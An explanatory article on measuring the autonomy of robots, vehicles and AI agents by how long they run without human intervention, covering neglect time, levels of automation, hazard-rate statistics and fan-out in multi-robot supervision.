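# Measuring autonomy by how long a system runs without human intervention, from robots to software agents

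## What it means for a system to run without a human

Researchers and engineers often measure a machine's autonomy by how long it runs before a person has to step in. This measure is old in robotics and has spread to self-driving cars and to AI agents, which are language models that can use tools to act on the world, for example by running code or sending messages. *Autonomy*, a survey chapter on human-robot interaction, gives the time a person can neglect a mobile robot as one working definition of its autonomy. Kim, Anthis and Sebo, in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, complain that their field rarely gets beyond a single scale of operating without human intervention. An intervention is any human act that changes, approves, rescues or stops what a running system is doing.

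A household thermostat can run for years unattended, but most surgical robots cannot do so even for a second. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) identified 49 surgical robots cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), 42 of which work only under a surgeon's continuous control. The FDA does not count such devices as robots, because they cannot perform surgery without a person directly controlling them (*Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*).

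In a narrow sense, the thermostat is the more autonomous machine. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, grant it both self-sufficiency (it can take care of itself) and self-directedness (nobody outside controls it), though only for its one small task and only until it drifts out of calibration. Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, express the point mathematically. A machine's behavior potential is the set of all courses of events that its algorithm can produce within a time limit, and its success potential is the subset that reaches the goal. Its "fulfillment" is the size of the success potential divided by the size of the behavior potential. A thermostat with a strong enough air conditioner cools the room in time from any starting temperature, so its fulfillment is 1 and it needs no help. Its behavior potential is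 still tiny, because it can only switch one appliance on and off. A long unattended run is therefore evidence about a machine's fulfillment, but not about how much the machine can do.

A system's danger is also separate from how long it runs without a human. A few surgical machines act on their own. *Surgery 4.0* describes lasers that reshape the cornea and robots that mill bone for an implant, each working through a programmed sequence while the surgeon supervises. Lee and colleagues caution that a robot's level of autonomy does not fully classify its risk, because the risk depends on the procedure. Similarly, a thermostat that fails after the same length of time can leave a hallway cold for an evening or ruin the stock in a vaccine refrigerator.

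### Four quantities in hours

Part of the trouble is that at least four different quantities are measured in minutes or hours, so it is easy to compare them as if they were the same.

Observed run time is the clock time that a system actually ran between one human intervention and the next. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a similar measure for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic timed each turn from when the agent started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and in early January 2026 one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. These figures reflect the product, its users and the tasks they gave it at the time, and Anthropic describes autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, not a fixed property of a model.

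Neglect time is how long, on average, a person can ignore a robot before its performance falls below a set threshold. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* gives the example of a very simple robot that drives along a compass heading until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. If it typically drives for two minutes before it stops, its neglect time is about two minutes, even if its operator checks on it every ten seconds.

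The permitted run time is how long a rule, an operator or a user allows a system to run without human intervention. On ships, a bridge alarm enforces such a limit by checking whether the officer on watch is still able to act. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted a standard for this alarm in 2002, and the Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore's *Bridge Navigation Watch Alarm System (BNWAS)* (2010) reproduces the text. The alarm stays dormant for 3 to 12 minutes, a period only the ship's master can set. Then a light flashes, and the officer must respond with a single action that restarts the period. If nobody responds within 15 seconds, an alarm sounds on the bridge. After another 15 seconds, one sounds where the master or a backup officer is, and 90 seconds later one usually sounds where other crew members are. On the longest setting, if an officer collapsed just after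 a reset, the system would not alert anyone off the bridge for twelve and a half minutes.

Those minutes don't measure how well the autopilot steers, and it might hold its course for days. The standard originally included a mode that turned the alarm on only when the autopilot was on, but Lloyd's Register, which inspects and classifies ships, passed on interim IMO guidance that crews should not use it. A system may also be allowed to do much less on its own than it can. Bradshaw and colleagues recall that NASA had a sizeable team of engineers direct its early Mars rovers, and left some of the rovers' autonomous abilities unused, because a failure would have cost so much.

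The time horizon, a measure from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, describes how hard the work is. It is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that this is not the length of time that agents can act autonomously. METR counts solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. An agent working through those problems unattended could have a very long observed run time without doing anything that takes a person more than an hour.

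Confusing how long a task takes a human with how long an agent runs leads to mistakes. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours, while Anthropic found that about one in a thousand Claude Code turns lasted 42 minutes or more. Both figures could describe the same run. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, and an agent seven times as fast would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes. Dividing one figure by the other therefore doesn't show that people use only a seventh of the available autonomy. Anthropic warns that the two are not directly comparable, though it also argues that users give models less latitude than the models could handle, which may well be true.

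### Three choices behind every figure

Even for one of these quantities, a figure means little without rules for which human actions end a run, which clock is used to time it, and how well the system must perform during the run.

Suppose a family turns the thermostat up a degree every evening. The thermostat's unattended run is one day if a new setting counts as an intervention, but years if only repairs count. Olsen and Goodrich faced this problem with robots and measured neglect time in two ways. In one, the experimenter puts the robot at a random spot with a random goal and times it until it stops making adequate progress. In the other, a real user directs the robot, and the run ends when either progress drops or the user gives a new instruction. The results differ because users often saw the robot heading into a dead end and stepped in while it was still making adequate progress by its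 own measure. Olsen and Goodrich consider the version with a user more accurate, but its result depends partly on the user, because someone who distrusts the robot steps in sooner and makes it score as less autonomous.

Software agents raise the same question about approvals. By default, Claude Code users approve each action by hand. Anthropic lists finishing, asking a question and being interrupted as ways a turn can end, but does not mention approvals, so it is unclear whether a long turn can contain several of them. Watching is even harder to classify. A surgeon gives a bone-milling robot full attention while it works but might never touch anything, so a log of interventions would be empty.

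How time is measured matters just as much. Olsen and Goodrich point out that anyone can raise a robot's neglect time by slowing the robot down, since it then takes longer to reach the next obstacle. The gain disappears if neglect is measured in meters instead. A software agent, by contrast, can look less autonomous when it does the same work faster. Anthropic offers a mode in which one of its models produces output 2.5 times as fast, so a 45-minute turn that consisted only of output would shrink to 18 minutes. Elapsed time also includes waiting, for instance while a slow computer runs a program's tests, which a measure of active time would leave out. METR avoids the effect of machine speed by timing humans, so its hours don't describe how long any system ran.

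Without a performance requirement, a robot that has stopped in front of a tree counts as running indefinitely, because it is still switched on, is harming nobody and has had no human help. The definition of neglect time includes such a requirement, but most figures for observed run time do not. The thermostat's perfect record also depends on the performance requirement chosen. The thermostat in Goodrich and colleagues' example controls only an air conditioner, and its goal is to keep the room at or below a set temperature. If the goal were to keep the room close to that temperature, the thermostat would fail every night in January.

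### Reading a log of runs

Once those choices are fixed, the statistics are fairly simple, though they are easy to misuse.

The hazard rate, written h, is the chance per unit of time that a system still running will fail or need help. Over a very short interval dt that chance is h × dt, so the chance of getting through the interval is 1 − h × dt. If h stays constant, multiplying these chances over many intervals gives the probability that a run lasts at least a time t:

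S(t) = exp(−ht)

The average run then lasts 1/h, which is the mean time between interventions. If h is 0.1 per hour, the mean is 10 hours, but the chance that a given run lasts that long is only exp(−1), or 37%, and half of all runs end before 7 hours.

Many runs end when the shift ends or the job is done, before anything has gone wrong. Statisticians call these runs censored, because we know only that the system lasted at least that long. Suppose a warehouse robot logs five runs. Three end when a worker has to free it, after 2, 3 and 5 hours, and the other two go well until the shift ends at 10 hours. Averaging only the three rescued runs gives 3.3 hours, and treating the ends of the shifts as failures gives 6. If the robot needs rescuing at a constant rate, the correct estimate of the average time between rescues is the total of 30 hours divided by the three rescues, or 10 hours.

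That calculation assumes that the stops are unrelated to approaching trouble. If the worker tends to end a run when the robot starts to look unsteady, and logs it as an ordinary stop, runs that were about to fail are recorded as time without trouble. Censoring also affects how to interpret the length of Claude Code's turns. A turn that ends because the agent has finished is a censored run with respect to interventions, so the median of 45 seconds does not measure how often the agent needs rescuing. It may largely reflect how small people's requests are.

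What if the log holds no interventions at all? The estimate of h is then zero, which nobody should believe. Surgeons face the same problem with complications they have not yet seen, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a shortcut known as the rule of three: after n patients without the event, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/n, provided n is above 30. For running time the derivation takes one line. Find the rate at which a clean run of length T would happen only 5% of the time:

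exp(−hT) = 0.05, so hT = 2.996, and h ≈ 3/T

Thirty hours with no intervention therefore give an upper bound of 3/30 = 0.1 interventions an hour, which supports a mean time between interventions of at least 10 hours. A system that needed 0.1 interventions an hour would have a 45% chance of running for an eight-hour shift without one, and a 5% chance of repeating the 30 hours. Supporting a mean of at least 1,000 hours would take 3,000 hours without intervention, or 125 days of continuous running.

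The rule ignores everything known before the run began. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that "it is better to be candid than conservative" and recommends using all the available information, because cautious upper bounds can backfire when used in later decisions. Suppose experience with a nearly identical robot is equivalent to observing about one intervention in 100 hours. In the simplest Bayesian treatment, the 30 clean hours add to that 100, the bound becomes 3/130, and the supported mean rises from 10 hours to about 43. That increase depends on whether the other robot really is nearly identical, which no formula can settle.

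The other assumption, a constant rate, can be far from true in real logs. If Claude Code's turns ended at a constant rate, with half of them over within 45 seconds, only one in a thousand would last longer than about seven and a half minutes. Anthropic found that the longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. The log evidently mixes quick questions with large jobs, so a single rate doesn't describe either kind of turn.

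Adding up time across machines relies on the same assumption. If the rate is constant, thirty robots that each ran cleanly for one hour support the same bound as one robot that ran cleanly for 30. But if trouble builds up slowly, as when a battery drains or small position errors accumulate, all thirty short runs could have ended before it showed. Conditions also have to stay the same. Bradshaw and colleagues note that a home thermostat is not designed to work as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica, and years of running cleanly indoors would support no bound there.

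## Levels of automation and robot autonomy, 1978 to 2014

An older way of describing autonomy ranks a machine by how much of the deciding its computer does and how much a person does, rather than by how long it runs without intervention. The best-known ranking comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Divers were then reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody could build a robot that would handle unfamiliar seabed jobs by itself. Engineers therefore had to divide each job between a person on the surface and a computer.

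### Ten levels for an underwater arm

Suppose the job is to take a nut off a bolt. At level 1 the operator decides what to do and the computer only carries it out. At level 2 the computer lists ways to grip the nut, at level 3 it also recommends one, and at level 4 it picks one, but the operator decides whether to use it. At level 5 the computer turns the nut once the operator approves. At level 6 it announces what it is about to do and goes ahead unless the operator stops it. At level 7 it does the job and then reports to the operator. At level 8 it reports only on request, and at level 9 only if it judges that the operator should know. At level 10 it also decides whether to do the job.

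The levels rank systems by who proposes an action, who approves it and who carries it out. Above level 6, they differ mostly in how much the operator is told afterwards, so a robot arm at level 9 may be no better at unscrewing nuts than one at level 7. The biggest step is from level 5 to level 6, because a level 6 arm starts turning if the operator says nothing, whereas a level 5 arm stays still.

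Level 6 is also the only level that involves a length of time. Sheridan and Verplank put no number on it, but say the operator has plenty of time to stop the action. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) uses a shorter version of the scale, in which the human has only a restricted time to veto. That time may be too short for the operator to notice the announcement. If an operator with several arms to watch glances at this one every two minutes, and it announces actions at random moments and waits 30 seconds before each, the glance will fall within the wait only a quarter of the time, and otherwise the arm is effectively at level 7.

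Someone who glances at a screen without preparation and has 30 seconds to object may not know enough about what the system is doing to decide. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes plant operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before they were due to take over, to get a feel for what the process was doing.

The levels also do not rank machines by how long they run alone. An irrigation controller that asks a farmer to approve its plan every Monday is at level 5 and runs for a week between approvals. A warehouse robot that chooses its own routes and reports afterwards is at level 7, even if a worker has to free it every hour.

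### Separate ratings for each stage of the work

Parasuraman and colleagues also divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A designer can set each stage anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, so one system can have four different ratings. A bone-milling robot with a fixed program rates high on carrying out actions and low on choosing them. A cockpit collision alarm rates high on gathering and analyzing information but low on carrying out actions, because it moves nothing. The two systems are hard to rank on the single scale.

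Separate ratings also help explain why more automation sometimes barely changes how long a machine runs unattended. Suppose a delivery robot needs human help with seeing once every ten hours and with choosing what to do twice an hour. If the two needs are independent and each occurs at a constant rate, the robot needs 2.1 interventions per hour, or one every 29 minutes on average. Perfect vision would raise the average time between interventions to only 30 minutes.

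Parasuraman and colleagues advise designers to judge a proposed level mainly by its effects on the people who work with the machine. Reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision are secondary criteria. These criteria guide the choice of a level but aren't part of the level itself, so the level alone doesn't show the risk. Lee and colleagues gave this warning about surgical robots.

### The mission, the environment and the operator's time

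In 2003 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a series of workshops to agree on how to measure the autonomy of unmanned vehicles. People from more than 20 government organizations attended the first one. The workshops led to NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2007). A washing machine, like a thermostat, runs without human help, but NIST did not want to rate it highly for that alone. ALFUS therefore has three axes: mission complexity, environmental complexity, and independence from humans.

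NIST proposed measuring an environment's complexity by dividing the number of moves open to a robot by the number that would serve its mission. The ratio is 1 in the middle of a flat, empty field, where every move serves the mission, and infinite where no move does. It is roughly the inverse of the "fulfillment" of Goodrich and colleagues, which describes a machine rather than an environment. NIST recognizes that the ratio misses some kinds of difficulty. It is 1 for both a railway and a tunnel through rubble, though the tunnel is much harder to get through.

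Human independence has several measures, including the operator's workload and whether the operator assigns whole missions or steers individual motors. The one closest to running time is the time humans spend intervening divided by the length of the mission. In its summary of the levels, NIST pairs bands of interaction time with the decisions that the human makes:

| Share of mission time spent interacting | What the human does |
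|---|---|
| Approaching 0% | Almost nothing; the system negotiates with the appropriate people |
| 6–35% | Sets strategic goals; the system keeps people informed |
| 36–65% | Approves decisions and sets tactical goals |
| 66–95% | Makes the decisions and provides waypoints |

Plain remote control falls below the last band. Pairing authority with interaction time is questionable, because an operator can have a lot of authority over decisions while spending little time on them. An operator who approves 20 decisions an hour at one second each belongs in the third row by authority but in the first by time, since the approvals take only 0.6% of the mission.

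The share of time also doesn't reveal how long the robot can be left alone. Let a be the average length of an intervention, u the average unattended stretch between interventions, and r the share of time spent intervening. Then

r = a/(a + u), so u = a(1 − r)/r

If r is 10%, the unattended stretch is nine times as long as the intervention. A robot that needs six minutes of help at a time runs alone for 54 minutes, and one that needs six seconds runs alone for 54 seconds. Both get the same score, but only the first leaves its operator free long enough to do other work. NIST notes that neglect tolerance, which is related to neglect time, might be another way to describe this measure. It also considered splitting interaction time into parts such as acting and monitoring. That would help with the bone-milling robot, which needs constant monitoring but little action from the surgeon.

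A robotic lawn mower in a level, fenced garden takes up two minutes of its owner's time per hour, or about 3%. A search robot looking for survivors in a collapsed building needs its operator for 24 minutes per hour, or 40%. On human independence alone, the mower is two bands higher. But the search robot has to find routes through broken concrete and tell a person from a pile of clothes. The mower would get stuck within a minute in that building, so its 3% depends as much on the garden as on the mower itself.

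Adding the three scores together wouldn't solve the problem. NIST asks whether scores of 5, 5 and 5 for mission, environment and independence are comparable to 2, 5 and 8, or to 7, 2 and 6, which also add up to 15. It leaves the question open, but reports that the participants generally agreed that a single number is too simple. In 2007, several ALFUS scales still had no definition, and the only weights that NIST allowed for a measure were zero and one.

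### The Defense Science Board's case against levels

In 2012, the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* recommended that the US Department of Defense abandon levels of autonomy. The board is a committee of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense. Its task force had reviewed many of the department's studies on levels and found them "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process."

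One objection is that a mission has no single level. A drone may take off and fly between waypoints automatically while a person points its camera and decides what to look at. The drone is then operating at several levels at once, and the mix changes between takeoff, the main part of the mission and landing.

The board also objected to how the military used the levels. Sheridan had meant them to describe how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment, but program managers turned them into a development plan, with each level a milestone on the way to the next. In the board's account, developers then concentrated on what the computer could do and neglected how people would work with it, including the displays that show operators whether the machine is following the mission's priorities. The resulting systems handled unexpected events poorly and needed extra staff to compensate.

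The board found that it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol by unmanned aircraft. Measuring how long the aircraft flew without intervention would not show that. But the staffing figure is weak evidence against levels in particular. The board itself attributes it to demand that outgrew the design, rising from a planned 20 continuous patrols to 85. A program that did not use levels could have made the same mistake.

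The board thought that the military underused proven autonomous abilities such as automatic landing. In place of levels, it proposed that designers ask which decisions belong to the vehicle's operator, the team leader and the mission commander, how the division of work between people and computers changes during the mission, and what the system gives up for each gain, such as flexibility for precision. These are good questions for a designer, but they produce no score, so a buyer could not use them to say which of two aircraft is more autonomous, a debate the board considered a waste of time and money.

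### A repair for human-robot interaction

Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014), in *Toward a Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, tried to keep levels while fixing some of these faults. Their framework also has ten levels, but for each one they specify whether the human, the robot or both do the sensing, planning and acting. A designer starts with the task and its surroundings, including how critical the task is and who is accountable for it, then works out which parts the robot should do and how well it can do them. The designer chooses a level only after these steps, then looks at how it affects matters such as workload and trust.

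This is an improvement for design, but the order of the levels still doesn't follow unattended running time. At the seventh level, the robot does the whole task and asks for help when it has difficulty, so a person could leave it alone until then. At the ninth, supervisory control, the robot also does the whole task, but a person watches it continuously and can override it, which takes more of the person's time than the seventh level does.

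Kim and colleagues' criticism of single scales covers both this framework and the ALFUS work. That seems a little unfair to ALFUS, which added two axes for this reason, but the criticism fits the field overall. They reviewed 500 papers on human-robot interaction, of which 235 stated or implied a definition of autonomy, and 178 of those defined it at least partly as the human operator's lack of involvement. Many such models also assume that more work for the human means less for the robot. Kim and colleagues give the counterexample of a drone swarm, which can require a lot of work from both its operator and its own software.

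### Levels as a shared vocabulary

The best argument for levels is that people who build, buy and regulate machines need a common vocabulary. The US Federal Aviation Administration included a table of levels in the *Automation* chapter of its design standard (2003). Standards bodies adopted the terms that the ALFUS group had agreed on, and carmakers and AI researchers later drew up their own levels. If two engineers agree that a function is at level 5, they agree that it must not act until someone approves, and they can test whether it meets that requirement.

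Levels of automation have worked less well for predicting how people will behave than as a vocabulary, which doesn't require predictions. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* describes a special journal issue that opened with a critique by the engineer David Kaber. In their reply, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that existing models may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often don't match what researchers observe there.

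Even as vocabulary, a level needs to be reported with how long the system operates at it and whether it changes during the job. A drone that does its whole job at level 7 on a 20-minute battery sustains that level for only 20 minutes. NIST distinguishes a system's nominal level from its level at a given instant, but had not settled how to define the two. A drone that drops to manual control whenever it loses its satellite signal is much harder to supervise than one that never does, especially if its operator needs close to the quarter of an hour that Bainbridge's plant operators allowed themselves before taking over.

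People can also limit a robot's autonomy because failure would have serious consequences, as they did with NASA's early Mars rovers. A low level of autonomy therefore may not mean that the robot is incapable of more.

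## Neglect time as a measure of robot autonomy, 2001 to 2021

Levels of automation describe who makes a robot's decisions. In the early 2000s, computer scientists at Brigham Young University proposed instead measuring a robot's autonomy by how long a person can ignore it. They wanted one person to run several robots at once, which works only if each robot can manage alone while the operator deals with the others.

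*Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy* (Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues, 2001) started from the delay in communicating with distant machines, which it put at about 45 minutes for Mars, five seconds for the Moon, and half a second between the group's own laptop and robot. If an operator ignores a robot in the next room for 45 minutes, it has to cope without new instructions for as long as a robot on Mars would. Engineers had already found ways to work with long delays, such as sending a list of waypoints instead of steering, and the group thought these would help with neglected robots too.

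The group's two robots had several modes. An operator with a joystick could steer a robot precisely but could hardly look away. In the fully autonomous mode, the operator could leave a robot alone for a long time, but it only wandered and mapped its surroundings. Goodrich and colleagues suggested, as a rule of thumb, that more autonomous robots can handle fewer kinds of task.

### The neglect curve

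A neglect curve shows how a robot's average performance changes with the time since its operator last paid attention to it. The neglect time is how long the curve takes to fall to the lowest performance the operator will accept. Under joystick control, the curve drops almost vertically. In simulations with 32 students, Goodrich, Crandall and Stimpson (2003), in *Neglect Tolerant Teaming*, found that performance fell to zero after about half a second, because the robot stopped when a student let go of the joystick to use the mouse. A fully autonomous robot has a flat curve, though often at a low level of performance.

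The individual runs behind a smooth curve may not be smooth at all. When Olsen and Goodrich's simplest robot meets a tree, its performance drops from full to zero in an instant. The average slopes gently only because the trees are at different distances. For a robot like this, the height of the curve at time t is the proportion of runs that last at least that long, which is S(t), the same quantity that describes a log of runs. If the hazard rate h is constant and the threshold is a fraction p of full performance, the neglect time NT is given by

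exp(−h × NT) = p, so NT = ln(1/p)/h

A robot that stops once every 10 minutes on average has a neglect time of 6.9 minutes at a threshold of 50%, but only about one minute at a threshold of 90%. A neglect time therefore means little without its threshold. *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface* (Crandall and Goodrich) sets the threshold at half of the robot's peak performance. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) mentions the alternative of being 90% confident that the robot won't fail.

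Neglect time also depends on the robot's surroundings. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a larger forest leaves the curve unchanged if the trees are just as close together, because the robot meets them just as often. If there are twice as many trees per hectare, a robot driving in straight lines meets one about twice as often, and its neglect time roughly halves. A neglect time measured in a tidy corridor is therefore a poor predictor of the same robot's neglect time in a cluttered one.

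### Attention demand, free time and fan-out

How long a robot can be left alone is a separate measure from how much work it then requires of its operator. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich called the first "neglect tolerance" and the second "interaction effort." They were reluctant to measure interaction effort in minutes, because most of it is thinking, and an observer can't tell whether an operator is planning a route or daydreaming. By 2005, Crandall and colleagues had redefined neglect tolerance as a pair of numbers, neglect time and interaction time. Interaction time (IT) is the expected time a human needs to bring a neglected robot back to peak performance.

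The two numbers give three others:

attention demand = IT/(IT + NT)

free time = 1 − attention demand

fan-out = 1/attention demand = 1 + NT/IT

Suppose a robot can work alone for nine minutes and then needs three minutes of help. It takes up 3/12, or 25%, of its operator's time, leaving 75% free, and its fan-out is 1 + 9/3 = 4. After helping the first robot, the operator can spend three minutes on each of three others and return to the first just as its nine minutes run out. With a fifth robot, each robot would wait 12 minutes for help and spend the last three below the performance threshold.

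Like NIST's share of mission time spent interacting, these ratios don't show whether a robot needs help every few minutes or every few seconds. Neglect times also vary from run to run, so two robots will sometimes need help at once and one has to wait. An operator may also fail to notice that a robot has stopped. *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) therefore treats waiting time as a separate quantity, along with how well operators divide their attention. Crandall and colleagues describe fan-out as an upper limit, which it would also be for a person supervising several software agents.

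When the robots differ, no single ratio applies, so Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to deal with the rest of the team. An earlier paper, *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance* (Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich, 2003), required only that the robots' attention demands add up to no more than 100%. That condition is too weak. If the robot above is paired with one that can work alone for two minutes and then needs two minutes of help, their attention demands are 25% and 50%, a total of only 75%. But whenever the operator spends three minutes on the first robot, the second spends a minute below its threshold.

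Fan-out can fall even when neglect time rises. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that accepts instructions written in formal logic and then works alone for a long time. If neglect time rose from 9 minutes to 30 but writing the instructions took 15 minutes instead of 3, fan-out would fall from 4 to 3.

### Slowing the robot down

Fan-out can also rise while the robots get less done. If the robot with a fan-out of 4 runs at half speed, its neglect time doubles to 18 minutes, because it takes twice as long to reach the next obstacle. If it still needs three minutes of help, its fan-out rises to 1 + 18/3 = 7.

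If one robot at full speed does one unit of work, and robots keep moving while their operator instructs them, four robots at full speed do 4 units and seven at half speed do only 3.5. If each robot instead stops while it is being instructed, three of the four robots, or six of the seven, are moving at any moment, and both teams do 3 units. The operator of the seven slower robots has three more to look after and gets at most the same amount of work done.

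In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood varied the speed of simulated robots searching a maze. They gave each participant more robots than the participant could use, and measured fan-out as the average number moving at any time. For a simple robot that stopped at every obstacle, halving the speed from 6 to 3 raised the fan-out from 1.21 to 2.54. The ground covered by the whole team in a given time, which is fan-out multiplied by speed, barely changed, from 7.3 to 7.6.

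The results were more striking for a robot that could bounce off obstacles and keep going. At a speed of 3, its fan-out was 4.44 and the team covered 13.3 units of ground. At a speed of 15, its fan-out fell to 1.62, but the team covered 24.3 units. A designer who wanted the highest fan-out would have chosen the team that covered the least ground. Slow robots can still suit some jobs, and Olsen and Goodrich give the example of studying the rocks and trees along the way.

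### Timing a robot alone or with its user

Olsen and Wood started by timing robots without a user, but these times were consistently longer than the times people actually left the robots alone. Videotapes showed that people steered robots away from dead ends early. They also didn't trust the robots to solve small problems, so they gave the robots short trips they thought were safe.

Olsen and Wood then timed robots in use, from each command until the robot stopped making progress or the user gave the next command, and called this activity time. This matched actual use better but no longer measured neglect, because the time counts even if the user watches the robot for the whole trip in case it overshoots. An operator whose robots have long activity times may therefore have no attention left for anything else.

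The two times are related by

AT = O × IT + NT

where AT is activity time and O is the share of the interaction time during which the robot is also working. O is close to 1 for a car, which is nearly always moving while its driver steers. It is 0 for a factory robot that stands idle during a day of setup and then runs for months. Olsen and Wood define fan-out as AT/IT, which works out as O + NT/IT. This equals the earlier formula only if the robot works throughout the interaction. Otherwise, the robot with nine minutes of neglect time and three of interaction time has a fan-out of as little as 3.

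Olsen and Wood couldn't observe interaction time directly, so they calculated it from the activity time and the measured fan-out. If their formula is right, robots with the same controls should need the same interaction time, however capable they are. In a race with eight participants and 18 robots each, the average fan-out was 1.46 for the simple robot, 2.94 for the bouncing robot and 5.11 for one that planned its way around nearby obstacles. The calculated values, called interaction effort, were 3.06, 2.77 and 2.88, and the differences were not statistically significant. In a maze with fewer obstacles, the planning robot's fan-out rose to 9.09, but its interaction effort was still 2.69.

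The agreement was weaker when speed varied. As the bouncing robots got faster and users could keep fewer of them moving, the calculated effort fell from 3.51 to 2.53. Olsen and Wood attribute the drop to users spending less time checking on robots and switching between them. If so, interaction time grows with the size of the team, and using an interaction time measured with one robot overestimates fan-out. If keeping track of four robots raised the interaction time in the earlier example from three minutes to four, the fan-out would fall from 4 to 3.25.

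Fan-out also depended on how hard people tried. Some of the students Olsen and Wood first paid to take part made little effort, and their fan-out was often low even though the videotapes showed they could have done better. The researchers then held races with cash prizes, and fan-out was much higher.

### Making people look away

A more controlled method is to give the operator a second task. In 2001, Goodrich and colleagues planned a test in which a person would steer a robot around the top floor of their building while counting down from 3,653 by sevens. The more subtraction people can do without the robot's performance suffering, the less attention the robot needs.

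Crandall and colleagues used this method with 40 students, who guided simulated robots through mazes in 120 ten-minute sessions. The students could help a robot for as long as they liked, then clicked a button that locked them out for a set time of 5 to 60 seconds, depending on how they controlled the robot. During the lockout, they worked with a second robot or did two-digit arithmetic. Crandall and Goodrich explain that students using a joystick had little reason to let go, so the computer also ended their turns after ten seconds.

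The lockout solves part of the problem Olsen and Wood ran into, because a distrustful student couldn't step in early. The result measures how long a robot can function without its user, which may be longer than people would choose to leave it alone.

The researchers also had to decide how to measure performance at each moment. Olsen and Goodrich had warned that current progress can mislead, since a robot may be getting closer to its target while driving into a dead end. Crandall and colleagues therefore measured the distance to the goal along the shortest open route, and divided the robot's rate of progress by its top speed. A robot that drives into a dead end then has negative performance, even if the goal is just behind the wall. But calculating the shortest route requires a complete map, which an operator exploring an unfamiliar building doesn't have.

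Crandall and colleagues compared three ways of controlling the robot: with a joystick, by telling it what to do at the next intersection, and by marking a series of waypoints on a map. In a maze of moderate complexity, a robot given waypoints performed at about 40% of capacity after 30 seconds of neglect, while performance with the other two methods was at or near zero. The joystick restored performance fastest but needed nearly constant attention. The longest period of neglect in the experiment was only a minute.

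The simulation results only partly carried over to a real robot. Crandall and colleagues repeated the comparison of intersection commands and waypoints with a wheeled robot in a maze of boxes they built inside a condemned building. Eight students who had driven the robot before played Tetris while they neglected it. With waypoints, the robot's performance again declined less under neglect. Waypoints had been the better method overall in the simulator, but in the building the robot performed better with intersection commands when it had the operator's attention. The main reason was that the real robot's position estimate was imprecise, so waypoints marked on the map sometimes ended up in the wrong place.

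### Predicting how a team will do

If neglect time and interaction time are useful, measurements of single robots should predict how well a team performs. Crandall and colleagues tested this in simulation. They first measured neglect and interaction curves with 13 people, both for intersection commands and for a more autonomous method in which the operator marks a region of interest and the robot plans its own route there. They used these curves to predict how long teams of three robots would take to collect nine goals, for every mix of the two methods and at three levels of maze complexity. Then 24 other people ran the teams.

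The predicted times were mostly close to the actual ones, especially in simple mazes, although the researchers note that the data were not statistically significant. Ranking the teams by predicted time also gave almost the right order from fastest to slowest, so a designer can compare possible teams without testing each one.

In complex mazes, people finished much sooner than predicted when two or all three of the robots used intersection commands. They had too much to do, so they parked robots in different parts of the maze and waited for a goal to appear near one of them. This worked because any robot could collect any goal, whereas the model treated the robots' jobs as independent. The model accounted for the operator's overload, predicting that a third robot would add nothing in these cases, but not for the benefit of parking the extra robot.

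Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich found that operator attention improved a robot's performance up to a point, beyond which more interaction made it worse. An operator who intervenes often may therefore make a robot look both less autonomous and less capable than it is.

### Programming time and the cost of failure

The formulas count the operator's time but not the engineers'. Olsen and Goodrich acknowledge that an autonomous robot may need extensive programming, and reprogramming whenever someone wants it to perform better. They regard this programming as a form of interaction, and say that the time the robot runs alone can be a small fraction of the time people spend on it.

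A robot that runs alone for 10 hours and then needs one hour of its operator's time has a fan-out of 11. If engineers also spend 30 hours improving its software after each run, and their time counts as interaction, the fan-out drops to 1.3. But if a hundred identical robots share the improvements, each accounts for 18 minutes of engineering per run, and the fan-out rises to 8.7. How much programming time matters therefore depends largely on how many robots use the program, which neither neglect time nor interaction time reflects.

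Users' distrust or confusion can shorten a robot's neglect time. Olsen and Goodrich warn that users who don't understand what a robot can do will ignore its abilities and plan everything themselves, so better documentation could lengthen its neglect time without any change to the robot.

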